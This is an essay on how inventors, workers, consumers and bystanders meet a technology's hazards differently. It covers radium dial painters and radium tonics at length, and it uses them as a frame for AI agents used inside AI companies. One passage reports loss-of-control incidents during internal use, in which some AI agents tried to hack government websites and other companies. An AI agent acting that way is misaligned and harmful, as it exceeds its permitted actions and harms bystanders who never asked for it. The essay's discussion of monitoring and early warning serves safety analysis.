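# Harms that fell on workers and consumers unlike a technology's inventors, from radium to AI agents

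## How makers, workers and consumers come to be exposed differently

The people who invent or develop a technology usually handle it before anyone else, sometimes for years. If they come to little harm, that is some evidence about the risk to people who encounter it later, at work or at home, but the evidence is weaker if those people are exposed differently, as they often are. The women who painted luminous watch dials in the early twentieth century, for example, swallowed radium from the tips of their brushes, which the chemists who prepared the paint had no reason to do.

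The same question now arises about AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks for someone. Staff at the companies that build agents use them heavily before public release, and their experience is one of the main sources of knowledge about how agents go wrong.

### Hazards and the ways people meet them

A hazard is a property that can cause harm, such as the toxicity of a weedkiller. That toxicity is the same in the inventor's flask, the farmer's tank and a bottle under the sink. An exposure pattern is the route, amount and duration of a particular person's contact with the hazard, along with their protection and susceptibility.

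The distinction between hazard and exposure comes from chemical safety. According to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals*, hazardous properties belong to the chemical, so data on them apply anywhere in the world, whereas exposure depends on conditions that may vary from place to place. The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry states in *What is Exposure?* that a chemical won't make someone sick without exposure, and that with exposure the outcome depends on how the chemical entered the body and how much of it did.

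Other fields define "hazard" differently. HealthKnowledge's *Risk and hazard*, a public health textbook, defines it as an "agent" with the potential to cause harm, meaning something like a germ or a poison, not an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an event or activity. By that definition, an AI system deleting a customer's records would be the hazard. In the chemists' sense, the hazard is the system's standing tendency to delete things without asking, which is present wherever the system is used. The chemists' sense is more useful for comparing groups of people because the hazard stays the same while the people vary.

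A laboratory toxicity test measures only how hazardous a substance is. A laboratory's safety record also depends on how its staff were exposed, and the two effects can't be separated using the record alone. Staff who handle a mild substance carelessly and staff who handle a highly toxic one under a fume hood can both go ten years without a recorded injury.

### Who meets the technology

Pesticide regulators sort people by how they are exposed to a product. *Guidance on the assessment of exposure of operators, workers, residents and bystanders* (Charistou, Coja and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, distinguishes four groups. Operators mix, load and spray the product, and they repair and clean the machinery. Workers enter a treated field or handle a treated crop as part of their job. Bystanders happen to be close by during the spraying or soon after it. Residents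 live, work or go to school next to the field, and may be there for up to 24 hours a day. The list does not include the chemist who devised the product. The definition of operators covers amateurs, such as home gardeners, but the guidance contains no exposure assessment for them.

A slightly different set of names is more useful for technologies in general. Makers are the people who invent, design or develop a technology, including the expert staff of the company that produces it. A downstream worker handles the technology for pay but did not design it. A consumer buys or uses it for their own purposes. A bystander is harmed by a technology that somebody else is using. With the weedkiller, the chemist is the maker, the farmhand is the downstream worker, the gardener with a bottle from the shop is a consumer, and the child on the other side of the hedge is a bystander.

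An insider is an employee of an AI company who uses its agents at work. Many insiders are also makers, but some, such as recruiters and lawyers, built nothing and may well use agents much as office workers elsewhere do. Security specialists use the word differently. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) discusses "insider threats", meaning employees or contractors who might steal, alter or misuse a model.

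### Five differences between one person's exposure and another's

The route of exposure is how a hazard reaches a person. Weedkiller can enter through the skin, lungs or mouth. Charistou and colleagues single out hand-to-mouth transfer in toddlers as an important indirect route, which a person would not discover through years of using a sprayer.

Exposure also differs in amount and duration. A large dose on one day and a small dose every day for a season can do different kinds of damage, so the European guidance compares each with its own limit. Makers do not always have the lower exposure, since anyone who works with the concentrate handles the product in its strongest form.

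People with more skill also tend to have more protection. A trained chemist wears gloves and knows which smells or rashes are warning signs. If the chemist is unharmed, it is hard to tell whether the gloves or the knowledge prevented the harm.

Susceptibility is how badly a given dose affects a given person. A child or someone already ill may be harmed by a dose that doesn't affect a healthy adult. The idea also applies to harms that aren't physical. A mistaken payment that one household can easily absorb can leave another unable to pay its rent.

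Finally, these groups differ in their power to stop or undo an exposure. A chemist can abandon an experiment, but a farmhand who walks off the field may lose the job. Under the European definitions, bystanders and residents are people who "take no action to avoid or control exposure", and they often do not know there is anything to avoid.

### AI agents and internal use

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things, to reach a goal somebody has given it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that a language model can describe investment strategies, while an agent can also execute the trades. An agent's tools determine which actions it can take, and how much it does without direction depends on how someone has configured it. Two people can therefore run the same model as very different agents, such as one that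 works in a folder of code and asks before each step, and one that has a bank login and instructions to proceed without asking.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a human or another AI system. This definition makes it fairly easy to identify bystanders, the people who made no request but whose money, files or inbox the agent affects.

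Internal use is the use of an AI system by the staff of the company that built it, before public release or alongside it. Definitions of the near-synonym "internal deployment" vary. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) limits the term to systems available only within the developing organisation, as does a Meta definition cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Delaney and colleagues also include released models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Some companies also keep "helpful-only" versions for research, designed to comply with any request.

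The comparison with weedkiller fits less well here, because an insider and a customer may be using different versions of a model with different tendencies, whereas the chemist and the gardener handle the same substance. If the versions do differ, so does the hazard, as well as the pattern of exposure.

The five differences still apply to AI agents. The route of exposure is the task and the tools, since an agent can reach an engineer through a code base and a pensioner through a bank account. The amount is the number of agents and the hours they run. Protection might be a sandbox, which limits what the system can touch, or an automated monitor that checks what it does. The relevant skill is often just being able to read the code an agent has written. A person might be more susceptible because they have only one copy of their family photographs.

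The harm a software error does depends heavily on whether the user can undo it, and people differ greatly in their ability to do so. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes someone who gave ChatGPT an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, ran the code, and lost all the data. A programmer who kept earlier versions of the file could have restored it in a minute.

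### Why internal use might give early warning

Insiders are worth listening to, partly because they have the strongest models first. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for roughly six months before its launch, and Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. When Mills (2026) reported on staff worries in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the public had no experience of those models to compare with that of the staff.

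Insiders also use agents on a scale that few customers could match. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. With 30,000 agents running, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 agent-days would occur about three times a day, provided the company's internal work can trigger it.

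Insiders also understand what they are looking at. When an agent does something odd, an engineer can read the log to see what happened and talk to the colleague who trained the model, while a customer may blame the website or themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes internal use working as its defenders would hope. Limited staff use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the existing tests had missed, so the company paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and restored access under closer monitoring.

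Together, these points suggest that if the people who use the most capable version, for the most hours and with the fewest filters, have little trouble, people who occasionally use a weaker, more filtered version should have less. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) makes a related argument about jobs. It concedes that the company's engineers occupy a "privileged position" but argues that their experience may still be an "instructive harbinger" of wider change.

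The argument seems sound for differences in capability and amount, but much weaker for the other differences. A company can learn a great deal about how agents do research and engineering by running thirty thousand of them on that work, but perhaps very little about how an agent argues with an insurer for someone who is ill and frightened. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, observes that companies learn about their systems largely through "dogfooding", or using their own products, and are therefore likely to find problems only after running into them. If so, they can find only the problems that arise in what their staff happen to do. Sheahan, writing on OpenAI's own alignment blog, accepts that some failures appear only once models meet the full range of real-world use.

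### Four things that "insiders will never meet it" can mean

When people say that insiders will never encounter a failure, they could be describing any of several situations. These call for different remedies, and the claim is literally true in only one of them.

Some failures never occur in the ways insiders use a technology. Suppose an agent that fills in benefit claims goes wrong only when the claimant has no fixed address. If nobody at the company uses it for such a claim, the company has no chance of seeing the failure, however many agents it runs. Only different users or different tasks will reveal it. Statisticians would call this a lack of overlap between insiders' and outsiders' uses.

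Makers may also encounter a failure too rarely to recognize it as a problem. If only a few employees use an agent to deal with a parent's hospital letters, the failure might turn up once a year and look like a fluke. More use does help in this case, and so does pooling reports from many people, because three similar failures are harder to dismiss as chance.

A third possibility is silent repair, in which skilled insiders regularly encounter the failure and correct it without reporting it, so the error leaves no record. One security engineer whom Anthropic interviewed described a proposal from Claude, the company's model, that was clever in a dangerous way, and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. An experienced user would fix such a proposal, while a less experienced one would accept it.

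It is hard to know how much goes unrecorded in this way, but staff reports are probably incomplete. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, relays OpenAI's claim that its automated monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, along with further incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Formal reporting may not fill the gap. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The template that Delaney and colleagues propose for these reports focuses on deliberate or goal-directed misbehaviour. It leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as incorrect code on a task that was too hard for the model, which skilled users are likely to fix as they work.

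Finally, a company's own staff may encounter a failure first. According to Pistillo and colleagues, this year's first real-world "bounded" loss-of-control incidents, which could do great damage but can still be contained, all began in internal use. This is to be expected if a failure requires a very capable model with wide permissions, because for a while only the company's staff have one. But the people who encounter a failure first are not necessarily the ones it harms. Some of the agents tried to hack government websites and other companies, whose staff were bystanders in the strict sense, since they had asked the agents for nothing and could not switch them off.

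## Radium dial painters: case reports, body measurements and the cohort study

In 1913 Sabin von Sochocky, a New York doctor who had also studied physics and chemistry, mixed radium with zinc sulphide to make a paint that glowed in the dark. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) gives the recipe as about 1 milligram of radium to every 30 or 40 grams of zinc sulphide. Radium gives off alpha particles, which travel only about the width of a hair through flesh, and zinc sulphide turns their energy into light. The company he co-founded, later the US Radium Corporation, made the paint in Orange, New Jersey, and hired young women, some only 15, to put it on watch dials. It employed as many as 250 of them at its wartime peak.

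Watch numerals are small and the hairs of a wet brush soon spread, so the women restored the tip by drawing it between their lips. They called this lip-pointing, and they swallowed a little paint each time. How often they did it depended partly on the adhesive in the paint. Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Radium Dial Workers* that water-based adhesive separated the hairs and was not too unpleasant in the mouth, so painters who used it pointed their brushes often. With an oil varnish, painters could use a glass rod or a metal pen instead. European painters used this kind of stylus, which is probably why they didn't suffer the injuries seen in America.

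The European comparison is weak evidence by itself, because plants on two continents must have differed in other ways. But the same difference could occur within one woman's working week. *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 1928 interview with a New Jersey painter who pointed the brush in her mouth when she painted paper dials with gum arabic, but not when she painted metal dials with varnish and turpentine.

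The Orange painters at first had a glass of water for rinsing their brushes, and in 1919 they had cloths, but the company took them away because both wasted paint. One painter remembered that von Sochocky told her, as he passed through the room in 1918, not to put the brush in her mouth because it would make her sick. If her memory was accurate, the inventor suspected the danger about five years before a dentist reported it. Most of the painters kept pointing their brushes with their lips until the mid-1920s.

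### Why swallowed radium stays in bone

Radium is in the same chemical family as calcium, and the body handles the two similarly. Most swallowed radium passes straight through the gut. In *Radium in Humans*, a 1994 review for Argonne National Laboratory, the biophysicist Robert Rowland estimates that about a fifth reaches the blood. The figure comes from an experiment in which elderly volunteers swallowed mock dial paint.

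Soft tissue loses most of its radium within days. Radium that reaches bone first settles on its surfaces. Some returns to the blood, and a small remainder becomes fixed in the mineral crystals, where it stays until the body replaces that piece of bone. Martinez and colleagues estimate that an adult's skeleton typically holds 20 to 40 per cent of an injected dose after a day, 6 to 12 per cent after a month and 2 to 4 per cent after a year.

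That last few per cent irradiates the surrounding cells for decades, because radium-226, the main form of the element, has a half-life of about 1,600 years. Alpha particles emitted in bone hit living cells, some close to the marrow where blood forms, whereas on the skin they mostly stop in the dead outer layer. Growing bone also retains more radium than mature bone, and 37.5 per cent of the workers in the current US study were teenagers when they started.

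### How the experts met radium

Radium specialists knew that it was dangerous, but mainly as a source of radiation from outside the body. Its decay products emit gamma rays, which pass through flesh and can burn skin or damage marrow. It also produces radon, a radioactive gas that people can inhale.

The US Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, checked almost all the radium sold in the country. Noah Dorsey, who ran its radium section until 1920, burned his hands during six and a half years of this work. His staff moved the radium tubes with forceps, worked behind lead screens, stored the radium in lead containers and kept their distance from it. Anyone whose blood count fell either moved to other work or took a holiday until it recovered. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had worked there, testified in 1928 that everyone at the Bureau was told about the dangers.

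In January 1922 the US Public Health Service began an 18-month study of the health of the section's employees. Its doctors examined 12 of them, though only five for the whole period. They took blood because radium workers elsewhere had shown low white-cell counts and aplastic anaemia, in which the marrow stops producing enough blood cells. They also placed dental X-ray film on different parts of the workers' bodies, found that the forehead was receiving rather a large dose, and changed the procedures to reduce it. They noticed that some radium tubes leaked radon and recommended electric fans.

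All of this was useful to people who worked beside tubes of radium. But Coursey points out that the investigators, although they suspected damage to the marrow, did not realise that growing bones and teeth would take up radium as they take up calcium. Better doctors might have missed this too, because nobody at the Bureau had a reason to put radium in their mouth, so even a close study of the staff's skeletons would probably have revealed little. Dial painters had been dying since at least 1922, but in 1929 the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics reported that blood tests every two months had shown no sign of injury at the Bureau for several years.

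### The first cases

In 1924 Theodor Blum, a dentist, published the first description of a dial painter with a stubborn jawbone infection, which he called "radium jaw". The next year Frederick Hoffman, an insurance statistician, described 5 dead and 12 living people with jaw infections and marked anaemia. Neither man had measured any radium. Harrison Martland, a pathologist who became the county's medical examiner, measured it with an electroscope, in which a thin metal leaf stands out when electrically charged. Radiation makes the air around the leaf conduct electricity, so the charge drains away and the leaf falls, faster when there is more radioactivity.

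Martland used it to detect gamma rays coming from painters' bodies and radon in their breath. Radon forms when radium decays, so someone who keeps exhaling it is likely to have radium inside them. His first major paper described three people in detail. One had died of anaemia, one was ill with a decaying jaw, and one was still healthy, but all three were radioactive. The healthy person's case shows that radium could be present in the body before any illness was.

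Early measurements were crude, and the result depended on the method. In April 1928 examiners working for the company, which was fighting the painters' lawsuits, held an electroscope two or three feet from five women and found nothing. The company had already given the state an altered version of a damaging report, as Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013) recounts. Also around April, Hughes had the same women breathe over screens coated with zinc sulphide, the compound in the paint, and saw flashes under a microscope for all five. In November an outside specialist, Gioacchino Failla, repeated the external test alongside the company's scientists and found that all five were radioactive.

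Martland identified the cause of the dial painters' illness before he understood the mechanism. He thought at first that radium lodged mainly in organs such as the spleen, liver and marrow, and that the jaw decayed because specks of paint on the gums stimulated the mouth's bacteria. Frederick Flinn, an industrial hygienist whom the company had hired, told Martland at a meeting in 1925 that he had found radium chiefly in the hard, chalky part of the bone. Flinn was right about this, but in 1926 he concluded that dial painting carried no industrial hazard. He changed his mind after seeing a Connecticut painter who had broken her thigh bone when she tripped, without falling. Her body contained about 100 micrograms of radium.

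Bone cancers appeared later, and by 1931 Martland had counted five bone sarcomas among 18 deaths of workers from the Orange plant. Fewer than one person in a thousand in the general population develops a bone sarcoma in a lifetime, so five in 18 deaths could hardly be chance. Together with the radium in the bodies, this is strong evidence that the paint caused cancer. But we can't estimate an ordinary painter's risk from these figures, because Martland's count covered only workers who had died.

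### How much paint the women swallowed

Flinn tried to measure this at a factory where painters shaped their brushes with a cloth. He had the painters save every cloth for a week and worked out how much paint the cloths held. Of the 10 grams of paint that a painter used each day, about 500 milligrams could have gone into her mouth if she had shaped the brush with her lips instead.

He did not calculate how much radium the paint contained, and the amount depends on whose recipe one uses. A microgram of radium-226 has an activity of about 1 microcurie (µCi). Rowland calculates that 500 milligrams of paint contained 13 to 17 µCi by Martland's recipe. Swen Kjaer, an investigator for the Department of Labor, had recorded a much weaker average mixture, which gives 2.5 µCi for the same amount of paint.

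If a painter worked 250 days and a fifth of the radium reached her blood, Martland's figures imply an initial systemic intake of 650 to 850 µCi, and Kjaer's imply 125. The smallest intake at which anyone in the Argonne records developed a bone sarcoma was about 100 µCi. A painter would have passed that level within two months by Martland's figures, but would have been only slightly above it after a year by Kjaer's.

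Both recipes may be accurate, because paint came in different strengths. A more basic problem is that the cloth may well have picked up more paint than lips would, and Flinn was drawing conclusions about women who lip-pointed from measurements of women who didn't. His test shows that a painter could have swallowed a harmful amount, but not how much any particular painter swallowed.

### The 1929 survey

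The Department of Labor then looked for cases across the industry. Its investigators visited 31 plants, including every important dial-painting plant and others that made radioactive preparations. They found 23 deaths and 19 living people with radiation poisoning. Of these 42 people, 33 were dial painters, each of whom had pointed brushes with her lips.

The survey's case counts alone don't show that painters fared worse than experts, because comparing risk also requires the number of people exposed. The investigators estimated that fewer than 2,000 people had ever painted dials in the United States. Thirty-three cases among 2,000 painters would be a rate of about 1.7 per cent. The other nine cases came from a group of unknown size. The MIT physicist Robley Evans later guessed that the country's refineries and laboratories had employed between 500 and several thousand radium chemists. If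 all nine were chemists, and there were only 500 chemists, their rate would have been 1.8 per cent, about the same as the painters'. If there were several thousand, it would have been far lower.

The nine were also very ill. Eight of them had died, compared with 15 of the 33 painters. Five of the eight had worked at the Orange plant, where the company both refined and used radium.

### The Argonne measurements

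To compare risks, researchers needed to know how much radium each person had taken in. From the 1930s Evans's laboratory at MIT, and later Argonne, traced former workers and measured what remained in their bodies. Part of the radon that forms in the skeleton escapes through the lungs, and the rest decays inside the body and produces gamma rays. The researchers measured the radon in the breath and the gamma rays separately and added the results. When they had only the gamma rays, they had to assume what share of the radon had escaped, which varied widely between people.

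They then worked backwards from the radium that remained to the amount that had first entered the blood. One early formula came from patients whom an Illinois hospital had injected with known amounts. It gives the fraction left after *t* days as

$$R(t) = 0.54\,t^{-0.52}$$

Under the formula, about 0.37 per cent of the radium that entered the blood remains in the body after 40 years, so each microcurie still present represents roughly 270 µCi that once entered the blood. A small error in the measurement or the formula therefore becomes a large error in the estimate of the original amount. Researchers later found that people with little radium lost it faster than the formula predicted, and revised the estimates. An old estimate of 10 µCi became about 24, while estimates near 100 hardly changed.

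Rowland compares radium intake across jobs within the industry. On average, painters took in more than 10 times as much as dial handlers, who touched the finished dials but did not paint them, and 100 times as much as manual staff with other jobs and some office staff.

The cancers followed a similar pattern. Besides bone sarcomas, radium caused carcinomas in the sinuses and in the air cells of the bone behind the ear, where radon collects. The table gives the numbers for all dial workers whom researchers had identified by 1990, including those whose radium had not been measured.

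| Dial workers | Number | Bone sarcomas | Head carcinomas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women, measured | 1,747 | 46 | 19 |
| Men, measured | 161 | 0 | 0 |
| Women, not measured | 1,910 | 18 | 5 |
| Men, not measured | 315 | 0 | 0 |

If the measured men had developed bone sarcomas at the women's rate, about four would have had one, and the chance of finding none would have been roughly 1 in 70. But very few men painted dials, and most had low intakes, so the difference between the sexes is largely due to the jobs they did.

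It is more useful to compare painters who started early with those who started late. Plants began to forbid lip-pointing around 1925, although some women continued for another year or two. Rowland found no radium-induced cancer among people who entered the industry after 1925, even though the Second World War brought in a large new workforce. A survey published in 1933 found painters still using 50 to 500 micrograms of radium a day, about what the old recipes imply for the 1920s, but much less of it was reaching their mouths.

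In the same years, plants adopted other precautions and employed fewer teenagers. Mesothorium, another form of radium that the Orange company had been adding to its paint, also went out of use. It caused more bone sarcomas per microcurie than ordinary radium, but it can't be the whole explanation, because painters at plants that used ordinary radium developed the same cancers. Few other single changes in industrial health seem to have done as much as keeping the brush out of the mouth, but the records can't completely isolate its effect.

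The harm fell unevenly among the dial painters. A. F. Stehney and colleagues at Argonne studied 1,235 women who had started work before 1930 and counted 529 deaths, compared with 461 expected from national rates. When they excluded the women who had died of radium-induced cancers, there were 455 deaths, compared with 460 expected. Most painters in this group lived as long as other women of their generation. The group leaves out some of the worst cases, because women with very large intakes had died before researchers could include them.

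### One painter's dose, recalculated

Estimates of the radium in one person's body can be uncertain. One woman began painting dials in Ottawa, Illinois, in 1923, at the age of 15. She lost a finger to bone sarcoma in 1967, developed a carcinoma in the bone behind her ear, and died in 1976. Eight measurements of the radium in her body between 1957 and 1974 ranged from 1.2 to 2.1 µCi. Argonne based its estimate on the last and lowest, although a note in her file warned that facial paralysis might have made the breath test unreliable.

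Martinez and colleagues (2025) used all eight measurements and modelled her as a growing girl, who would absorb about 30 per cent of the radium she swallowed and deposit more of it in bone. They estimate that she swallowed a little over 300 µCi in total, about a quarter of the 1,369 µCi that Argonne's figure implies. That is 0.29 µCi a day while she was lip-pointing, roughly a tenth of the lower estimate from Flinn's cloths.

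If other teenage painters' figures change in the same way, radium did its damage at smaller intakes than Argonne thought. The ranking of jobs would probably stay the same, because a fourfold error, though serious for one woman's dose, is small compared with a hundredfold difference between painters and office staff.

### The makers who died

Radium also harmed people who developed the paint. Edwin Leman, the chief chemist at Orange, had worked with radium for 14 years when he died of aplastic anaemia on 5 June 1925. Martland carried out the autopsy with von Sochocky's help and found raised levels of radium in several organs. This led von Sochocky to suggest examining the dial painters, and within days the two men were measuring Sarah Maillefer, who died on 18 June.

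Von Sochocky's health also declined from 1925, and he died in 1928 of what Coursey calls radium poisoning, a term that then covered several different illnesses. His body had contained so much radium that he had to correct his electroscope readings for its radiation.

Leman had a disease that doctors at the Bureau of Standards had been watching for. Chemists could develop it from working close to strong sources of gamma rays, breathing radon, or taking in radium dust. By 1921, von Sochocky had supervised the refining of about 30 grams of radium, roughly 100,000 times the amount in a painter's daily supply of paint. Leman had certainly taken some radium into his body, but nobody can now say how much of the damage came from radioactive material inside him and how much from sources around him in the laboratory.

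Martland's 1931 list of 18 dead workers from Orange includes four male chemists, all with anaemia as the cause of death. Researchers exhumed one of the chemists in 1969, 47 years after he died, and calculated an intake of only 0.2 µCi each of ordinary radium and mesothorium. Four of the bone sarcoma patients Martland had described had intakes of about 240 µCi or more. Rowland suggests that gamma rays in the laboratory, rather than radium in the body, may have caused the chemist's anaemia.

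The two kinds of injury overlapped. Many of the early painters also had severe anaemia. The Argonne records include a radium chemist, first exposed in 1912, who developed a bone sarcoma in 1933. A painter in the same records started work in 1918 and had a bone sarcoma by 1923, ten years before the chemist's tumour could have served as a warning to painters.

Makers had reason to fear radium, and some of them died of it, but the precautions that suited their own exposure would have done little to protect dial painters. Forceps and lead screens do not keep paint off the lips. Regular blood counts might have caught some of the anaemias, but probably not the bone cancers that appeared years after a woman had left the job.

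### Weak points in the comparison

Researchers often found former painters because they were already ill, which makes the risk look higher than it was. In a 1983 analysis, Rowland and colleagues counted 42 bone sarcomas among 1,468 female painters who had survived at least five years after starting work, or 2.9 per cent. Including only women who had lived for two years after their first measurement left 13 sarcomas among 1,257, or 1 per cent. This restriction also excludes real cases, such as women who died before anyone could measure them, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

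The same problem may exaggerate the contrast with the experts. After newspapers made the painters famous, researchers were perhaps more likely to hear of a painter with a bad jaw than a chemist with one. This could distort the number of cases in each group, but it less easily explains the differences in average intake between painters and their own colleagues, or the absence of cancers among later recruits.

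Sex may affect the risk of bone sarcoma independently of the job. Rowland and colleagues applied the relation between dose and bone sarcoma in female painters to people exposed in other ways, such as through medicine or laboratory work. It predicted 17.3 sarcomas among 138 women, of whom 15 had developed one, and 10.9 among 347 men, of whom only 3 had. Either men are less susceptible, or the men in the files are not typical of men exposed to radium. If men are less susceptible, part of the difference between the mostly male chemists and the mostly female painters is due to sex rather than to how they were exposed. The comparison between women who started before lip-pointing ended and those who started afterward avoids this problem.

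The company's president had a different explanation. He said the firm had kindly hired many people who were too unwell for other jobs. Stehney's figures are evidence against this. If the painters had been sickly from the start, they should also have died early from causes other than the radium cancers, but they did not.

Gamma rays are the main complication in separating the dial painters' exposure from the chemists'. At Orange the company's laboratory and dial painters were on the same site, and Kjaer suggested in an unpublished memo that rays from the laboratory might account for the severe anaemias there. Nobody seems to have followed this up, and no surviving records allow an estimate of the dose. Some of the painters Martland described may therefore have suffered partly from the same exposure as the chemists. Painters elsewhere also sat in front of a pot of radium paint and a tray of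 finished dials, so they were exposed to gamma rays, though more weakly than the experts, as well as to the radium they swallowed.

Among 1,261 female painters, Rowland and colleagues counted 26 deaths from breast cancer, against 16 expected. Gamma rays from paint held close to the chest could explain the excess, but deaths did not increase with the estimated external dose. Another study found an excess at Orange and Ottawa but only 15 per cent of the expected number at the Connecticut plant. The cause is still unknown. The evidence that radium caused bone sarcomas is clearer, because they rose steeply with the amount of radium that had entered the blood.

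### The present follow-up

The US government ended the Argonne programme in 1993, when more than 1,000 of the people it had measured were still alive. A new team has since returned to the records as part of the Million Person Study, an investigation of low-dose radiation in American workers and veterans. The team is tracing deaths up to the end of 2019 among 3,276 dial painters and handlers who started work between 1913 and 1949, 96.4 per cent of them women. By 2021, Martinez and colleagues had confirmed that 86 per cent of the group had died.

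Almost half of the group started in the 1940s, after lip-pointing had ended, so they can serve as a low-dose comparison. The team plans to calculate the dose to each organ, year by year, and to include radiation from outside the body as well as from swallowed radium, which could help answer the questions about gamma rays and breast cancer. The team will also study conditions that earlier researchers did not, including dementia and Parkinson's disease.

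By 2025 nearly all the workers had died, but the team had yet to publish results on causes of death. It was still working through hundreds of gigabytes of scanned files and recalculating doses. The results will allow better comparisons of painters with handlers and of early recruits with later ones, but not of painters with the experts, because the group contains no chemists.

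## Radium tonics: what happened to buyers and to makers who took radium themselves

While dial painters were swallowing radium unintentionally, other Americans were paying to drink it, and some of the people who made or promoted radium medicines took them too. The makers were often exposed in the same way as their customers, so they had a better chance of noticing the harm than the chemists at Orange did.

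The best-known tonic was Radithor, which William Bailey sold from East Orange, New Jersey, between about 1925 and 1930. *Radithor (ca. 1928)*, a history from Oak Ridge Associated Universities, describes a half-ounce bottle of distilled water containing at least 1 µCi each of radium-226 and mesothorium (radium-228). Bailey offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove a bottle contained less, and nobody did. He also guaranteed the product was "harmless in every respect".

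Radithor was dangerous because it contained the radium its label promised, but many rival tonics contained none. *Radium* (Daugherty, 2025) quotes an exposé that said one of them, Radol, had as much radium in it as dishwater.

A bottle cost $1, and a case of 30 was meant to last a month. The minimum course was one bottle a day for three to five months, or two or three a day in severe cases. Bailey sold about 400,000 bottles. Many people with modest incomes could not afford a full course, which probably protected some of them from harm.

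### Medical approval

Bailey called himself a doctor, but he had dropped out of Harvard after three semesters. A court had already jailed him for taking orders for cars he planned to build in an abandoned sawmill. But drinking radium also had support from industry and doctors. The Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, the largest American producer, ran a research laboratory and from 1913 supported a journal, *Radium*, in which doctors reported their results. According to Coursey, the American Medical Association approved the company's solutions for internal use in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. The historian Maria Rentetzi, interviewed for Popular Science's *The radioactive ‘miracle water’ that killed its believers*, says radium became mainstream medicine because the radium industry wanted it to.

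Some of the early research was serious. Frederick Proescher, who directed Standard Chemical's laboratory, injected 34 people with radium and published details of 16 who had arthritis. He reported that patients tolerated doses of up to 1,000 µCi well, and put the lethal dose at 60,000 µCi. In a review for Argonne National Laboratory, Rowland estimates that a woman injected with 1,000 µCi over months or years has a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a bone sarcoma or head carcinoma. That risk starts about five years afterwards, so Proescher's patients may well have felt fine while he was observing them.

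Regulators had little power over Radithor. Bailey kept his medical claims off the packaging, so the Food and Drug Administration could not stop the sales. The Federal Trade Commission, which could act against false advertising, ordered him in December 1931 to stop calling the product harmless, but he had already closed the business.

### Eben Byers

Eben Byers, a Pittsburgh steel executive and former US amateur golf champion, hurt his arm on a train in 1927. His doctor, Charles Clinton Moyar, prescribed Radithor. Byers felt better, sent cases of it to friends and gave some to a racehorse. He stopped taking it in 1930, when his teeth began to fall out. Surgeons later removed most of both jaws, and he died in 1932, aged 51. The recorded causes of death were jaw decay, a brain abscess, anaemia and pneumonia. Time reported that a close friend, Mary Hill, had died of radium poisoning the autumn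 before.

Moyar denied that radium had killed his patient, Byers, and blamed blood diseases that had brought on gout. He offered himself as evidence, saying "I have taken as much or more radium water", and he was healthy at 51, the same age as Byers. He also said he had never lost a patient to radium treatment, though he said he never had more than a dozen patients on it at once.

It is hard to establish how much Byers drank. The doctors who reported on his autopsy estimated about 1,400 bottles, which at 2 µCi each would have held 2,800 µCi. They also reported 74 µCi of radium in his body, while another expert had calculated 36 micrograms, or roughly 36 µCi. When investigators exhumed him in 1965, they found only 6.1 µCi. Much of the mesothorium had decayed by then, but radium-226 loses less than 2 per cent of its radioactivity in 33 years, so the early figures were probably much too high.

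Argonne calculated from the 1965 measurement that 349 µCi of radium-226 and 600 µCi of mesothorium had entered his blood. If his gut absorbed a fifth of what he drank, he swallowed nearly 5,000 µCi, the contents of about 2,400 bottles. ORAU says he averaged three bottles a day for two years, or about 2,200 bottles, so the autopsy report's count may be too low.

The gap could have other explanations. The one-fifth absorption estimate is for dial paint, and if Byers absorbed a third of the radium in his water, 1,400 bottles would be enough. At 1 µCi a bottle, the radium-226 implies about 1,750 bottles and the mesothorium 3,000. Bailey guaranteed only a minimum, so he may have added extra mesothorium, which was cheaper. But the mesothorium figure is less certain, because by 1965 only about a fiftieth of the mesothorium in Byers's body at death was left to measure. Even the lowest bottle count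 implies an enormous dose, so none of this casts much doubt on the cause of his death.

### Makers and promoters who took radium

Bailey died of bladder cancer in 1949, aged 64. Investigators exhumed him in 1970 and found that he too had taken in a lot of radium. His body contained nearly equal amounts of two forms of radium, as Radithor did, so he probably drank his own product. Some of the radium may have come from elsewhere, because he sold other radioactive goods and, according to Time, had once worked for the US Radium Corporation. Popular Science attributes his death to radium, but Rowland does not, and bladder cancer is not one of the two cancers that the Argonne studies firmly linked to radium.

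H. A. Seil, who worked for Standard Chemical, swallowed two 50 µCi doses of radium to measure how quickly the body gets rid of it. About 20 µCi should have reached his blood, but his remains implied that 73 µCi had, so he had probably taken more than the doses he published. Herman Schlundt, the chemist who advised the US Radium Corporation, also took radium by mouth, to see how fast it would clear from his urine. Everett Field, a doctor who had briefly managed the New York office of Standard Chemical's sales company, claimed to have given 6,000 intravenous radium treatments in 12 years.

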